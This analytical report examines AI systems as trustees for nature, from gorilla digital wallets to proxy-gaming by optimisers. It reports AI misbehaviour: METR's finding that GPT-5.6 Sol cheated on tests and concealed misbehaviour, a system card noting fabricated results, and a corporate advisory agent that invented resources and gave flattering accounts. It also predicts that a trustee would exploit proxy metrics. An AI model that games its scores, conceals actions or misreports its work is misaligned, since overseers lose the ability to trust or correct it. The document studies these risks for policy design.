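The Rwandan pilot tested "interspecies money", an idea of the novelist and former foreign correspondent Jonathan Ledgard. An animal gets an account, and people who live nearby earn money from it by looking after the animal. *Digital Wallets for Endangered Wild Animals* (Ledgard and Meijaard, 2021) proposed such accounts for orangutans. Scientists and other human signatories would decide how to spend the money in the orangutan's interest.

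Ledgard's company, Tehanu, tried the idea on mountain gorillas in August 2024, working with the Rwandan government in Volcanoes National Park. The fullest account is by Callesen (2026), in *What gorillas with digital wallets can teach us about financing nature*, an article for the World Economic Forum. The system worked in four steps:

1. A network of 73 motion-activated cameras photographed the gorillas, and software identified each one by the pattern of its nose.
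2. Tehanu linked each identity to a digital wallet that already held Rwandan francs.
3. A language model drew on several hundred ecological studies to infer what the gorillas most needed, such as snare removal, habitat protection or veterinary care. The team checked the results in interviews with rangers, vets and local people.
4. When a ranger completed a task, someone logged and reviewed it. A human trustee then authorised a payment to the ranger's mobile money account.

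Adastra, the contractor that built the model, describes it in *Tehanu Uses Generative AI to Redefine Conservation and Species Protection* (2025). The company used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, so the gorillas' representative was probably an ordinary chatbot model supplied with research papers and field data.

### How much did the AI decide?

Published accounts disagree about who controlled the money. Adastra says verified actions "automatically triggered" payments. Another supplier, Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes an "automated pipeline" that could "infer and act on" the gorillas' interests. ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, a more sceptical news report, also says the AI spent the money.

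In Callesen's account, however, a human trustee authorises payments. In Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, supporters of the idea write that Tehanu itself acted as trustee and used AI to "help identify" what the gorillas needed. In The New Times' *Rwanda deploys AI to boost gorilla conservation*, Ledgard gives the example that the AI might "suggest" that a ranger remove a snare. Callesen's version is more likely because it is the most detailed and fits what Ledgard and his supporters say, while the suppliers have a commercial reason to emphasise automation. Both versions could be partly true if the software sent the money after a person approved it.

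On that reading, the model was a consultant, because it helped decide which tasks were worth paying for but a person could refuse to pay. The gorillas could not object to the model or the person, and the trustee was the company whose idea was being tested.

Adastra says the model produced its ranking in 13 minutes, compared with 24 hours for human experts, and was about as accurate. It also says the model's results showed that experts had underestimated the importance of security and digestive health. Adastra's *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025) goes further, claiming that the AI identified the animals' priorities more accurately than scientists because it lacked human bias.

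The contractor gives no data to support its claims. The claim to be more accurate than scientists would be hard to prove, because if a model and a panel of experts rank the gorillas' needs differently, someone has to find out which ranking leads to fewer injuries or healthier infants. The model also learned about gorillas from scientists' papers, so it could easily have absorbed their biases. Adastra's best-defined result is 93% accuracy at recognising faces, which shows that the software could tell the gorillas apart but not that the model understood their needs.

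### What the gorillas' money bought

The accounts mostly give snare removal as their example of a paid task. None lists the payments, their amounts or the number of people paid, and none reports any change in the gorillas' injuries, health or numbers. The notice for Ledgard's 2025 talk, *Money as Memory*, says the pilot showed that the wallets "can make payments in line with AI-inferred gorilla interests". This is a claim that the payment system worked, and it leaves open whether the gorillas benefited.

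It would also be hard to show that the payments were additional. The Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund reported some years earlier that it and the park authorities were already removing 700 to 1,000 snares a year. If a ranger would have removed a snare on a normal patrol, paying for its removal may be fair to the ranger but gives the gorillas no extra protection. ExplorersWeb reports that the money came from existing conservation funding, so the pilot may have redirected money that would have gone to conservation anyway. A growing gorilla population would not prove that the scheme worked either, since Brookings puts the existing growth rate at 3% a year. A better test, modelled on the Ugandan trial of payments for trees, would offer payments in randomly chosen patrol areas and then count the snares in all patrol areas.

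Callesen reports that Tehanu has also valued the gorillas at $3.55 million each, or about $1.55 billion for Rwanda's 440 or so animals, which she compares to 10% of the country's annual GDP. The estimate includes both aesthetic and economic value, although Adastra attributes it mainly to tourism. The $1.55 billion is the value of an asset, like the price of a house, while GDP is a year's output, so the comparison does not mean that the gorillas produce a tenth of Rwanda's income. Callesen says the estimate is meant to justify representing gorillas in the economy. None of the accounts suggests that the model tried to increase the estimate.

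The gorillas are an unusually easy case because scientists have studied them for decades. Two members of Tehanu's team said in Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation* that this was one reason for choosing them. Brookings says the company plans further pilots with elephants in India and beech trees in Romania, and a working group led by supporters has discussed reaching 100 species by 2030. For most of those species, there will be much less written material for a language model to draw on.

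Tehanu also told Finextra that it was still deciding whether the system should represent individuals, species or whole landscapes. The choice affects what the model should recommend. With a wallet for one old beech, it might recommend paying for a fence to keep deer away from the tree. With a wallet for the forest, it might recommend paying to protect saplings instead, and with a wallet for the deer, it would recommend neither.

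### A voice for an estuary

An advocate that can't spend money has to persuade people. In *Exploring a biocentric LLM-based assistant in environmental decision-making with more-than-human representation*, Felix, Correia and Pedroso-Roussado (2026) tested whether a language model could do this for the Tagus Estuary in Portugal. They built an assistant that used ecological data to represent the estuary and compared it with one that put human interests first. Participants discussed an imaginary decision about where to build a new university campus.

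Talking to the estuary's assistant rather than the other one did not significantly change where people chose to put the campus, but it led them to reflect more on the environment when they explained their choices.

Such reflection could matter in a real planning decision, where opponents can challenge the stated reasons and a council might attach conditions to protect the birds. It could also just give people a more thoughtful way to defend a choice they had already made. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody built the campus and the participants had nothing to lose. Both groups had an assistant, so the experiment also doesn't show how either would compare with people who had none.

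Some AI advocates are closer to performance than to representation. Goodbye Monkey's *S.A.N. (Sentient Advocate of Nature)* is an AI orangutan that appears in films and on social media, and whose mission is to protect the rainforest. The studio says the character has helped raise over $100,000 for conservation. A mascot can be useful for fundraising, but its statements are not evidence of what orangutans need.

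### When the adviser works for a company

In Trellis' *Algorithmic greenwashing*, people who lead the UN Global Compact's work on nature describe a different problem with an AI agent they built to advise companies. The agent was supposed to draw on a database of over 1,000 resources and suggest how each company could reduce its harm to biodiversity. They tested it on a composite character, an operations director at a Kenyan food processor whose customer had sent a biodiversity questionnaire.

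The agent immediately drafted polished answers that the director could send without assessing anything, and it didn't ask what the company knew about its effects on nature. In other tests it invented resources and described companies' actions as favourably as possible. The builders attribute this behaviour to the reassuring corporate language in the model's training data, combined with its training to be helpful. This is their interpretation of their own tests, and they give no figures for how often the behaviour occurred.

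They improved the agent by giving it less freedom. It now asks five or six questions about things like the company's sector, location and budget to narrow the database to 30 to 50 relevant resources before it gives advice. They also stopped it from judging whether a company meets a reporting standard, so it can't falsely reassure a company that it is "on track" to meet one.

### How much do language models value nature?

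Several studies find that language models place substantial value on nature when researchers ask them directly, despite what the greenwashing agent might suggest. Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* summarises one such study, which a journal has accepted for publication. Jaung collected choice experiments from 21 countries and put the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

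In a choice experiment, people choose between plans that differ in cost and in what they do for the environment. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each, then calculate:

willingness to pay = weight on the environmental gain ÷ weight on cost

If the choices imply a weight of 0.02 for each hectare of forest saved and 0.05 for each euro of cost, people would pay €0.40 per hectare (0.02 ÷ 0.05).

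The models' answers implied higher values than people's across countries and types of environmental benefit, with the largest gap in Western countries. The models' values were particularly high for benefits that don't depend on people using nature, such as a species' existence and its preservation for future generations. This would seem to suit a trustee for nature, since a price based on crop pollination leaves those benefits out.

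But a high willingness to pay can also mean that a model gives little weight to cost. If the weight on each euro in the example fell to 0.025, the implied value would double to €0.80, even with the same weight on the forest. A language model doesn't pay the tax or lose the fishing ground, so its answers may understate the cost to people who would. Jaung warns that strict protection based on such values could hurt small-scale fishers, farmers and people who depend on forests.

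*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, put questions from a German environmental survey to 31 models and compared their answers with those of 2,552 people. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both concern for the environment and attitudes towards it, and only four scored below on both. But 22 models fell within the range that covers about two-thirds of the population, so most models' answers would not be unusual for a German.

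The models' answers were less favourable to nature when they had to name a price. Most put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at €50 to €200, below the German Environment Agency's estimate of €300. They also tended to recommend that polluters pay less than the models' own damage estimates.

Kunkel and colleagues also found that a model's score shifted when they assigned it a role, such as chief financial officer or environmental campaigner, or when the user claimed to hold one of those roles. An AI developer therefore can't rely on a model's usual answers to keep a trustee loyal to nature, especially if the trustee talks to people who want permission to build.

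Models may also share leanings. Li and Yu (2026), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave major models surveys written for investors. The models were more willing than the investors to give up financial returns for environmental and social improvements, and their preferences were much more uniform. Jaung, by contrast, found differences between the three open models. If most models share a view, asking several would add little.

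### Learning which land to protect

CAPTAIN is a program for choosing conservation areas, with an explicit objective that its users can change. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes how it is trained by reinforcement learning in simulated landscapes, where species spread or die out as people disturb the land and the climate changes. The program uses monitoring data to decide where to spend a limited protection budget, and its reward depends on the outcome, such as how many species survive.

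With the same budget, CAPTAIN saved more species than choosing land at random or choosing the places with the most species. The second method can waste money on places that share the same species. If two neighbouring valleys have the same 40 species, protecting both may save fewer species than protecting one valley and a hillside with ten different species. In a test on the trees of Madagascar, CAPTAIN also met conservation targets more reliably than Marxan, a widely used planning program.

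The researchers also tried other rewards. When they rewarded the program for the area it protected, it protected more land but lost more species. Suppose a budget can buy either 1,000 hectares of cheap hillside or 100 hectares of expensive valley where most of the rare plants grow. A program rewarded for area would probably buy the hillside.

The success with species is limited because the reward is calculated from an exact count of the remaining species, which is available in a simulation but not for a real forest. Another limit is that the Madagascar test measured how much of each tree species' range the plan covered, which is easier to check than whether the trees will survive.

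### How close is an autonomous trustee?

The table compares the systems by what they work from and who has the final decision.

| System | What it observes | What it pursues | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tehanu's gorilla model | Research papers and field data | The gorillas' inferred needs | Identify tasks worth paying for | The human trustee |
| Tagus assistant | Ecological data | The estuary's interests | Talk to the person deciding | That person |
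| Global Compact agent | A company's answers and a database | A suitable plan for the company | Recommend resources | The company |
| CAPTAIN | Maps of species, threats and costs | The reward its users choose | Propose areas to protect | The planners who use it |

None of them is an autonomous trustee. They can't hold land or money in their own right, and people can ignore their recommendations. CAPTAIN makes spending decisions by itself only inside its simulations.

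Tehanu could give its model much more authority without a technical breakthrough, because the wallets and payment system already exist. If the company stopped requiring the trustee's approval, the model's ranking of needs would directly determine how the money is spent. The technology for acting on such a ranking is much further along than the evidence that the ranking helps gorillas.

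## Which failures should be expected if an AI advocate optimises ecological proxies?

An AI trustee told to maximise an ecological proxy would probably do some good at first and then neglect whatever the proxy leaves out. None of the AI advocates described above controls land with such an objective, so this prediction relies on an analogy with biodiversity offsets, which fits some causes of failure better than others.

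### How far the analogy holds

When people had something to gain from a nature metric, they often raised the number by more than they helped nature. An AI trustee whose objective is the same metric would also have a reason to raise the number, so it might produce a similar gap. This argument is weakened by the fact that the trustee, unlike a developer, would not profit from selling houses. If offsets disappointed mainly because people wanted to cut costs, a loyal AI could do much better with the same metric, but its loyalty would not help if the metric itself was at fault.

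An AI trustee should reduce some causes of failure. Unlike a developer's consultant, a loyal trustee would gain nothing from a low estimate of the damage. Where a council has no ecologist, an AI system could read every report and compare each site with new satellite images every month. It should also catch simple errors, such as the mismatched site areas that Rampling and colleagues found.

These improvements are not guaranteed. The company that supplies the trustee may need good results to win its next contract, which would bring back the profit motive. AI can also put new errors into the records. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that in the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the model's tested behaviour, OpenAI acknowledges instances of "fabricating research results". If a trustee invented a bird survey, checking the spreadsheet's arithmetic might not reveal it.

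Other causes of failure would remain however loyal the trustee was. Researchers have found no reliable link between English habitat scores and birds or beetles, and a more loyal trustee would not change that. If the score counts plants but not insects, spending on insects would still not raise it. No amount of data would let the trustee know what would have happened otherwise. In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) proposes AI systems designed to avoid harming life on Earth as a whole, and names poor understanding of large environmental processes as a clear limitation.

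Three problems could get worse. The first is the search for loopholes, because software can test far more options than a consultant can, so it will find more that score well when they shouldn't.

The second failure is uniformity. Imagine 100 reserves whose managers each have a 10% chance of choosing a harmful mowing date. If they choose independently, about ten reserves will suffer, and insects from the others can recolonise them. If one AI system chooses for all 100, there is a 90% chance that none will suffer and a 10% chance that all of them will. The average damage is the same, but if the system chooses badly, no healthy reserve is left to supply new insects.

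The third is that other people will have AI agents too. A landowner's agent could study which sites the trustee buys, then advise the landowner to provide whatever the trustee measures. Maier and colleagues describe the general problem of a system changing the world it is trying to predict, an effect that grows with the system's influence. A trustee that buys three fields a year would barely affect how farmers manage their land, but one that spends a national conservation budget could change it across the country.

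The analogy is weaker for extreme outcomes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a model would need to test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. It takes no position on whether the claim is true. Useful features include other agents that react flexibly, surprises the designer did not foresee, and restrictions that the AI system can tamper with. The paper concludes that a model with the necessary features may be too complex to analyse rigorously. In offset markets, people have reacted flexibly and unforeseen results have been common, so these markets are better evidence about everyday failures than a small simulated world is. But no developer in these markets has been able to outwit every regulator at once, so their record is weak evidence of what an AI system with that ability would do.

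Some environmental measures have also held up well under pressure. Morris and Peng's *Beyond Human Values* compares the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, with the Convention on Biological Diversity. Governments could measure ozone depletion and tie it to the production of particular chemicals, and the atmospheric levels of the main ones have fallen. No single indicator could capture biodiversity loss, which made it easier for governments to hide their failures, and they fully met none of the convention's 20 targets for 2020. The treaties also differed in other ways, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on countries that had not joined. Even so, the comparison suggests that a trustee would be safer using a measure close to the cause of harm, such as the amount of pesticide entering a river, than a general score for nature.

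### AI systems that exploit their scores

Some AI systems already use shortcuts to score well on tests without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem as intended.

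METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon" on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The result depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
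| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Other test results and the long-term trend led it to believe that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. The 270-hour figure is roughly what an examiner who missed the cheating would have recorded. Similarly, a trustee's reported habitat gain may depend as much on who audits it as on the state of the land.

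METR believes that a task's wording and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. The report's independence is also limited because OpenAI had to approve it under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also saw signs that the model concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that people had detected this, which suggests they would notice more serious problems too. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, if a trustee's audits suddenly became clean, someone would need to find out whether the trustee was behaving better or only reporting better results.

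In a software task, an AI model can try a trick, see its score within seconds and try another, while a new grassland may take ten years to show results. A trustee is therefore more likely to learn to exploit things it can test quickly, such as a scoring spreadsheet, a satellite image classifier or the wording of a survey report, than the land itself. This is a prediction, as METR did not test models on ecological work.

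### A budget spent on biodiversity units

Because England's metric is published, we can calculate what an agent would do if it pursued nothing else. A hypothetical trustee has £2 million and aims to gain as many biodiversity units as possible. Plenty of wheat land is for sale, and creating and maintaining any new habitat costs £20,000 per hectare over 30 years, including the land, so the trustee can afford 100 hectares. This cost is invented, and it is the same for every habitat to isolate the effect of the metric.

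The woodland's difficulty and delay come from *Can we trust BNG for woodland?* (Stuart, Gall and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Woodland Trust. The ten years for neutral grassland and fifteen for lowland meadow are assumptions.

| New habitat on wheat land | Units per hectare before risk | Difficulty | Delay | Units after risk | Gain over wheat per hectare | Gain from £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
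| Other neutral grassland, good condition | 12 | 1 | 0.700 | 8.40 | 6.40 | 640 |
| Other broadleaved woodland, moderate condition | 8 | 1 | 0.586 | 4.69 | 2.69 | 269 |
| Lowland meadow, moderate condition | 16 | 0.33 | 0.586 | 3.09 | 1.09 | 109 |

The trustee would spend everything on neutral grassland. Dividing the money equally between the three habitats would gain only 339 units, 301 fewer. The meadow's low score does not depend on the assumed fifteen years. Even if a meadow could be created instantly in good condition, it would gain only 5.92 units per hectare (24 × 0.33 − 2).

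This happens because the metric has no diminishing returns. The hundredth hectare of grassland earns as many units as the first, so an agent that maximises units has no reason to plant a wood instead. A conservationist might value the first wood in a district of wheat fields far more than another field of grassland. Miles and colleagues cite research showing that landscapes with several habitats are more diverse and stable, but the formula has no term for habitat variety.

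Different costs could abruptly change the trustee's choice. With grassland at £20,000 per hectare, the trustee would choose woodland only if it cost less than about £8,400 per hectare. A drop in the cost of woodland from £8,500 to £8,300 would switch the trustee from planting no trees to planting only trees.

Removing the profit motive could even make the trustee's choices less varied than a landowner's, because a landowner who sells units considers their price, whereas a trustee that only counts units would ignore it. Stuart and colleagues report that woodland units cost between £30,500 and £57,125 in October 2024. At the lower price, the 2.69 units from a hectare of new woodland would sell for about £82,000. If costs were the same, a landowner would therefore earn more from woodland if grassland units sold for less than about £12,800 each. The woodland market is still small. Developers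 bought only 3.18 hectares of woodland habitat, including individual trees, between February 2024 and June 2025.

England's landowners have devoted 44% of their planned area to other neutral grassland, even though their tastes, taxes and land differ. A single agent that devoted 100% would take the same tendency further. We can be highly confident that a single agent would concentrate more on one habitat than the landowners do, but only moderately confident about how much more, because real costs vary and suitable land would run out.

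A hundred hectares of flower-rich grassland would probably support much more wildlife than the wheat it replaced. The Royal Society defends using habitat as a proxy because doing so is consistent with evidence that area-based conservation is effective. Miles and colleagues add that "other neutral grassland" covers at least four distinct plant communities, so the new fields could differ from one another. But all of these communities earn the same units, so the trustee would have no reason to choose the one with the most insects.

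Outcomes can be worse when the trustee already manages varied land. A hectare of ordinary broadleaved woodland in poor condition is worth four units, and bringing it into moderate condition would add fewer than four. Felling the trees and creating neutral grassland in good condition would give 8.40 units, a gain of 4.40. A trustee that had only the formula would therefore fell the wood, unless it could bring the wood into good condition within 16 years. England's trading rules prevent a developer from making this exchange, but a designer who copied only the formula would remove that protection.

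Small differences in the instructions also matter. If the trustee were told to maximise the units it owns instead of the units it gains, it could buy lowland meadows already in good condition. Each hectare would add 24 units to its total without changing the wildlife.

A thorough search would also find unusual entries in the official tables. Defra gives traditional orchards a high distinctiveness score of 6 and rates them easy to create. An orchard in good condition would be worth 18 units per hectare before the delay factor, so it would score higher than neutral grassland if the tables allowed it to reach that condition within 21 years. Changing one number in a government table could switch a whole programme from grassland to orchards.

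The trustee would also have a reason to argue for the exceptions that planning authorities can allow. An honest trustee could use an exception to restore a heath that the standard formula undervalues, but a trustee that maximised units would have a reason to describe every site as exceptional. Stuart and colleagues could not find details of any case where an authority had allowed an exception, partly because no one collects planning data centrally.

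### Four other proxies

The table gives predictions for habitat units and four other common proxies. These predictions apply to a trustee that pursues one proxy strongly and has little else to restrain it.

| Proxy | Predicted failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat units | Large areas of one habitat that is easy to create | High |
| Species counts | More searching and more common species, with little help for rare ones | High for extra searching, moderate for the rest |
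| Satellite greenness or tree canopy | Dense plantations or lush fields in place of open and varied habitats | High |
| Sound recordings | Land managed for noisy animals near the microphones | Low to moderate |
| Population of one flagship species | More of that species and little attention to others | High for neglect, moderate for harm |

**Species counts** depend on how hard people look. Suppose a wood contains 50 inconspicuous species, and a surveyor has a 20% chance of finding each one on any visit. One visit would find about ten, and ten visits about 45 (50 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰)). A trustee rewarded for the number of recorded species could more than quadruple the count by paying for extra visits. A designer could prevent this by fixing the number of visits, but the trustee could still raise the count by replacing one rare beetle species with two common ones. If the count includes introduced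 species, the trustee could also plant foreign trees, like the tropical American species on the planting list for Uganda's Gangu forest.

The closest evidence is from the simulations in which CAPTAIN, the program for choosing conservation areas, outperformed a rule that picked the most species-rich places. They suggest that the number of species surviving across a region is a much better objective than the number found at each site, though it is harder to measure. Confidence in this prediction is only moderate because the simulations tested how to choose land, and nobody has watched an AI trustee manage a real reserve by its species count.

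**Satellite greenness** is usually an index that compares two kinds of reflected light. Leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, which people can't see:

greenness = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)

As an illustration, a well-fertilised wheat field in May might reflect 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red, giving a score of 0.82. A dry heath might reflect 30% and 10%, giving 0.50. A trustee that maximised the score would have a reason to fertilise or irrigate the heath, which would destroy it as a heath.

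A canopy target has a similar effect, because a dense plantation can cover the ground as completely as a natural forest. The closest evidence comes from carbon markets. Miles and colleagues cite criticism that credits for short-term carbon storage encourage people to plant a single fast-growing non-native species, even though diverse native forests store more carbon in the long term. Those markets pay for carbon rather than canopy, so the evidence is indirect. Confidence is still high because a plantation increases canopy cover in the same way it increases stored carbon, and because satellite images can't show whether hunters have removed the animals.

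**Sound recordings** can cover remote places cheaply, because a microphone can run for months while software identifies the calls or rates how varied the sounds are. A trustee judged on these recordings might put bird feeders and ponds near the microphones and neglect the quiet land between them. Orchids, fungi and most beetles would add nothing to the score.

The software could also learn the wrong cues. Maier and colleagues give the example of a program trained to recognise insects in photographs that associates them with leafy backgrounds and fails when the background changes. A program that identifies birds by sound might similarly learn that a rare bird usually sings near running water, and report the bird whenever a recording includes a stream. This prediction has the lowest confidence of the five because it rests mainly on reasoning. The insect example comes from photographs and does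 not involve a trustee trying to raise a score.

**A flagship species** is a well-known animal or plant that conservationists use to win support for a wider cause. Its population is harder to game in some ways, because having more gorillas is part of the goal of gorilla conservation. But a trustee may find a way to increase the population without looking after anything else. The Californian almond company did something similar when it controlled the mice and toads that might eat its native bees. This was a farming project, so the company wasn't neglecting a duty to the toads, but a trustee rewarded only for the number of bees would have the same reason to remove the toads.

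The count can also be wrong. At the 93% accuracy that Tehanu's contractor reported for recognising gorillas, about 70 in every 1,000 identifications would be wrong. If the system recorded some of those errors as new animals, adding cameras could increase the official population even if no gorillas had been born.

The effect on other species depends on how the trustee helps the flagship one. Removing snares to protect gorillas also protects antelopes, while giving gorillas more veterinary care does little for them. A species that needs a large, intact forest may therefore be a fairly safe proxy if the trustee can't feed it, breed it in captivity or bring in more animals from elsewhere.

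### Would a capable AI know better?

A capable language model might understand what a metric is for. Asked to spend £2 million on wildlife, it could notice that 100 hectares of similar grassland is a strange answer and explain that Defra itself calls the units a proxy. CAPTAIN can't do this because it optimises whatever reward its users calculate. This difference is a serious reason not to assume that a language model will behave like a simple optimiser.

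However, understanding an intention doesn't guarantee acting on it. METR counts strategies that a task disallows as cheating, so written rules don't always keep a model to the intended method. METR doesn't say how often GPT-5.6 Sol understood that it was breaking a rule, so some of the cases could be misunderstandings, and a later model might follow instructions better. The relevant test for a trustee would compare its explanation of the goal with what it does when a worse plan earns a higher score.

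A trustee could also combine many measures. Morris and Peng propose training AI systems on "Earth feedback" alongside human preferences. This feedback would draw on environmental limits, models of the planet's climate and other systems, Indigenous ecological knowledge, databases of products' environmental effects, and live sensors. Korecki argues that an AI system designed to protect the biosphere would have to pursue several objectives at once.

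Using more measures leaves fewer gaps, but it also matters how they are combined. If one plan scores 90 for plants and 10 for birds, and another scores 49 for each, a trustee that maximises the average would choose the first plan, which averages 50 but is terrible for birds, while one that maximises the lower score would choose the second. Neither method would help an animal that both measures miss, such as a beetle that depends on dead wood.

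Morris and Peng acknowledge that there is no neutral way to combine carbon levels, extinction rates and water shortages into one signal, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each. They also warn that an AI system might learn to use the language of environmental concern without the reasoning behind it. A trustee could then mention every threatened species in its report without letting any of them affect which plan it chooses.

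The strongest objection to the predictions above is that nobody has to tell a trustee to maximise anything. Morris and Peng's proposed system would show people the trade-offs and let them choose. A farmer might see one plan with more profit and another with cleaner water, instead of a single recommendation. The predictions would then apply much less directly, because the AI would be an adviser and people could reject a plan that looked absurd.

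Selection could still create pressure to maximise. Suppose a government hires ten AI advisers and each year renews the contracts of the five whose sites gain the most habitat units. None is told to maximise units, but the government keeps those whose advice produces the most, and their suppliers will notice what wins contracts. This pressure would probably be weaker and slower than a direct instruction, so the failures would be milder and people would have more time to correct them.

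Another option is to give the trustee a prohibition instead of a target. Korecki proposes a minimum rule that AI should not harm the biosphere, because it is easier to recognise damage than to say what makes nature flourish. Such a rule would stop the trustee from felling the poor-quality wood to gain 4.40 units. It would be less helpful on a heath, where burning kills some plants and animals this year but leaving the land alone lets trees take over. To decide which of these counts as harm, the trustee would need some idea of what the heath should become.

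## Which safeguards have worked, and would they hold for an AI trustee?

Large multipliers have the most evidence of any safeguard in nature policy, though that evidence is weaker than it looks. The case for bans, fixed targets and payment after delivery rests more on good reasoning than on tested results. Each of these safeguards has a counterpart for an AI trustee, and the counterpart usually fails in the same way as the original.

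### Large multipliers

In their 2019 review, zu Ermgassen and colleagues found that researchers most often attributed an offset's success to a high ratio of offset to damage. They warn that the ratio may explain less of the success than it seems to, because larger offsets tend to have higher totals whatever their quality, and because high ratios may be more common in older, better-tested policies.

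Researchers disagree about how large a multiplier should be. According to van der Lee and colleagues, some want multipliers above 100 to be nearly certain of no net loss, while others think less than five can be enough, particularly in fresh water. They propose calculating the figure for each project:

1. An ecologist describes the damage and the expected gain as ranges of possible values instead of single figures.
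2. A computer draws one value from each range, divides the damage by the gain, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each answer is the multiplier that would have been just enough in that draw.
3. The regulator decides what risk of a net loss to accept. For a 10% risk, the regulator uses the multiplier that was enough in 90% of the draws.

In their example, a project destroys five hectares of riverbank habitat, and the developer offers to build ponds. On average, a hectare of pond should be as productive as a hectare of riverbank, but the result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half the average. To keep the risk of a net loss to 10%, the developer needs about 10.3 hectares of ponds, compared with 8.4 hectares for a 20% risk and 12.3 for a 5% risk. A straight swap of five hectares would have only about a 41% chance of avoiding a net loss.

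Mixing two kinds of offset can be cheaper than relying on one. In the example, ponds alone would cost $8.76 million. Restoring damaged riverbank alone would cost $9.47 million, because the restored land would probably be much less productive and the developer would need 55.7 hectares of it. Combining 14.4 hectares of riverbank with 4.9 hectares of ponds would cost $6.58 million for the same level of risk.

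No multiplier can make up for an offset that fails completely. If a pond has a 25% chance of drying out, making it ten times larger still leaves a 25% chance of having nothing. Two ponds that fail independently have only about a 6% chance of both drying out, so spreading the work over several sites helps more than enlarging one. The method also assumes that developers and regulators act in good faith. Even honest assessors disagree, and van der Lee and colleagues cite research in which differences between assessors changed offset credits by about 34% on average.

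Land for offsets can also run out. *Local conditions and policy design* simulated compensation policies in parts of Australia, Brazil, Indonesia and Mozambique, and none achieved no net loss of biodiversity. One reason was a shortage of land to protect or restore. A higher multiplier would make that shortage worse.

The counterpart for an AI trustee is a safety margin. Its designers could tell it to accept a harmful exchange only if the predicted gain is several times the loss, or to judge each plan by the low end of its range of outcomes. This guards against ordinary errors, but if the score leaves out beetles, even a large margin won't ensure that any are protected. The trustee also shouldn't estimate its own uncertainty. If it reported a standard deviation of 10% for the ponds instead of 50%, the requirement would fall from 10.3 hectares to about six.

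### Like-for-like rules and bans

A like-for-like rule limits what a developer can exchange, and a ban removes some habitats from trade. England's trading rules, for example, stop developers from replacing poor-quality woodland with grassland.

Restrictions can also have drawbacks. *Biodiversity offsets perform poorly for both people and nature* (2024) found that local planning constraints in England led to poor offsets for biodiversity, and that removing the constraints brought significant improvements. Keeping an offset close to the damage may therefore mean passing over better land farther away. People near the development might still prefer the local site, because they lose the green space.

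Australia has recently tried a stricter approach. Its parliament passed the main changes to the national environment law on 28 November 2025, with different parts starting at different times, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). The law prohibits projects with "unacceptable impacts" on nationally protected species and places, according to a legal note on Mondaq. For a threatened species, the definition refers to irreplaceable habitat that the species needs to remain viable in the wild. Projects that cause other lasting damage have to pass a net gain test.

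The strength of the ban depends on its wording. Allens' *Federal environmental reform*, another law firm's guide, reports that the Senate removed references to "likely" unacceptable impacts. The minister can now decide that an impact is unacceptable only if the project will have that impact. A developer could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover a mine that would probably, but not certainly, destroy a frog's last breeding pond.

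The net gain test has more exceptions than the ban. Allens explains that where regulations don't define a net gain, the minister decides whether a project achieves one. The consultancy Sodali says the minister can also approve projects in the national interest that bring no net gain, though not projects with unacceptable impacts. Developers can pay into a restoration fund instead of arranging an offset. The Australia Institute (2025), a think tank, calls this option a free pass to "pay to destroy". The law partly addresses this objection by requiring the minister to rule out payment for a species if its official protection statement says so. It is too early to know how any of these rules will affect wildlife.

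The equivalent for an AI trustee is a hard constraint, a rule it may not break however much a plan would raise its score. Software can apply such a rule to every plan, however persuasive the developer. But the dispute over "likely" would remain, because someone would have to decide how probable the harm must be before the rule applies. If the rule forbade only actions that were certain to destroy irreplaceable habitat, the trustee could approve five projects that each had an independent 60% chance of doing so. The chance of losing at least one habitat would then be 99% (1 − 0.4⁵).

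A rule against any risk would prevent useful work, since even a careful burn on a heath can get out of control. Forbidding only actions with a 1% or greater risk of disaster would still allow 100 separate actions with a 0.9% risk each, which together would have about a 60% chance of causing at least one disaster. The designers would therefore have to limit the total risk over time as well as the risk of each action.

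The trustee would also need a map or description to recognise irreplaceable habitat. If it still had a reason to raise some other score, it would tend to use all the land the map or description left unprotected. An old wood that a surveyor had recorded as scrub would then be in more danger than under a manager who had walked through it.

### A fixed target instead of a forecast

Avoided-loss offsets reward developers for gloomy forecasts. Simmonds, Sonter and colleagues (2019), in *Moving from biodiversity offsets to a target-based approach for ecological compensation*, propose doing without the forecast. A government first sets a measurable target for each species or ecosystem, such as a number of animals or an area of forest. What developers owe then depends on how much exists now:

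- If the species or ecosystem is below its target, developers have to add more than they destroy.
- If it is at its target, they have to replace what they destroy.
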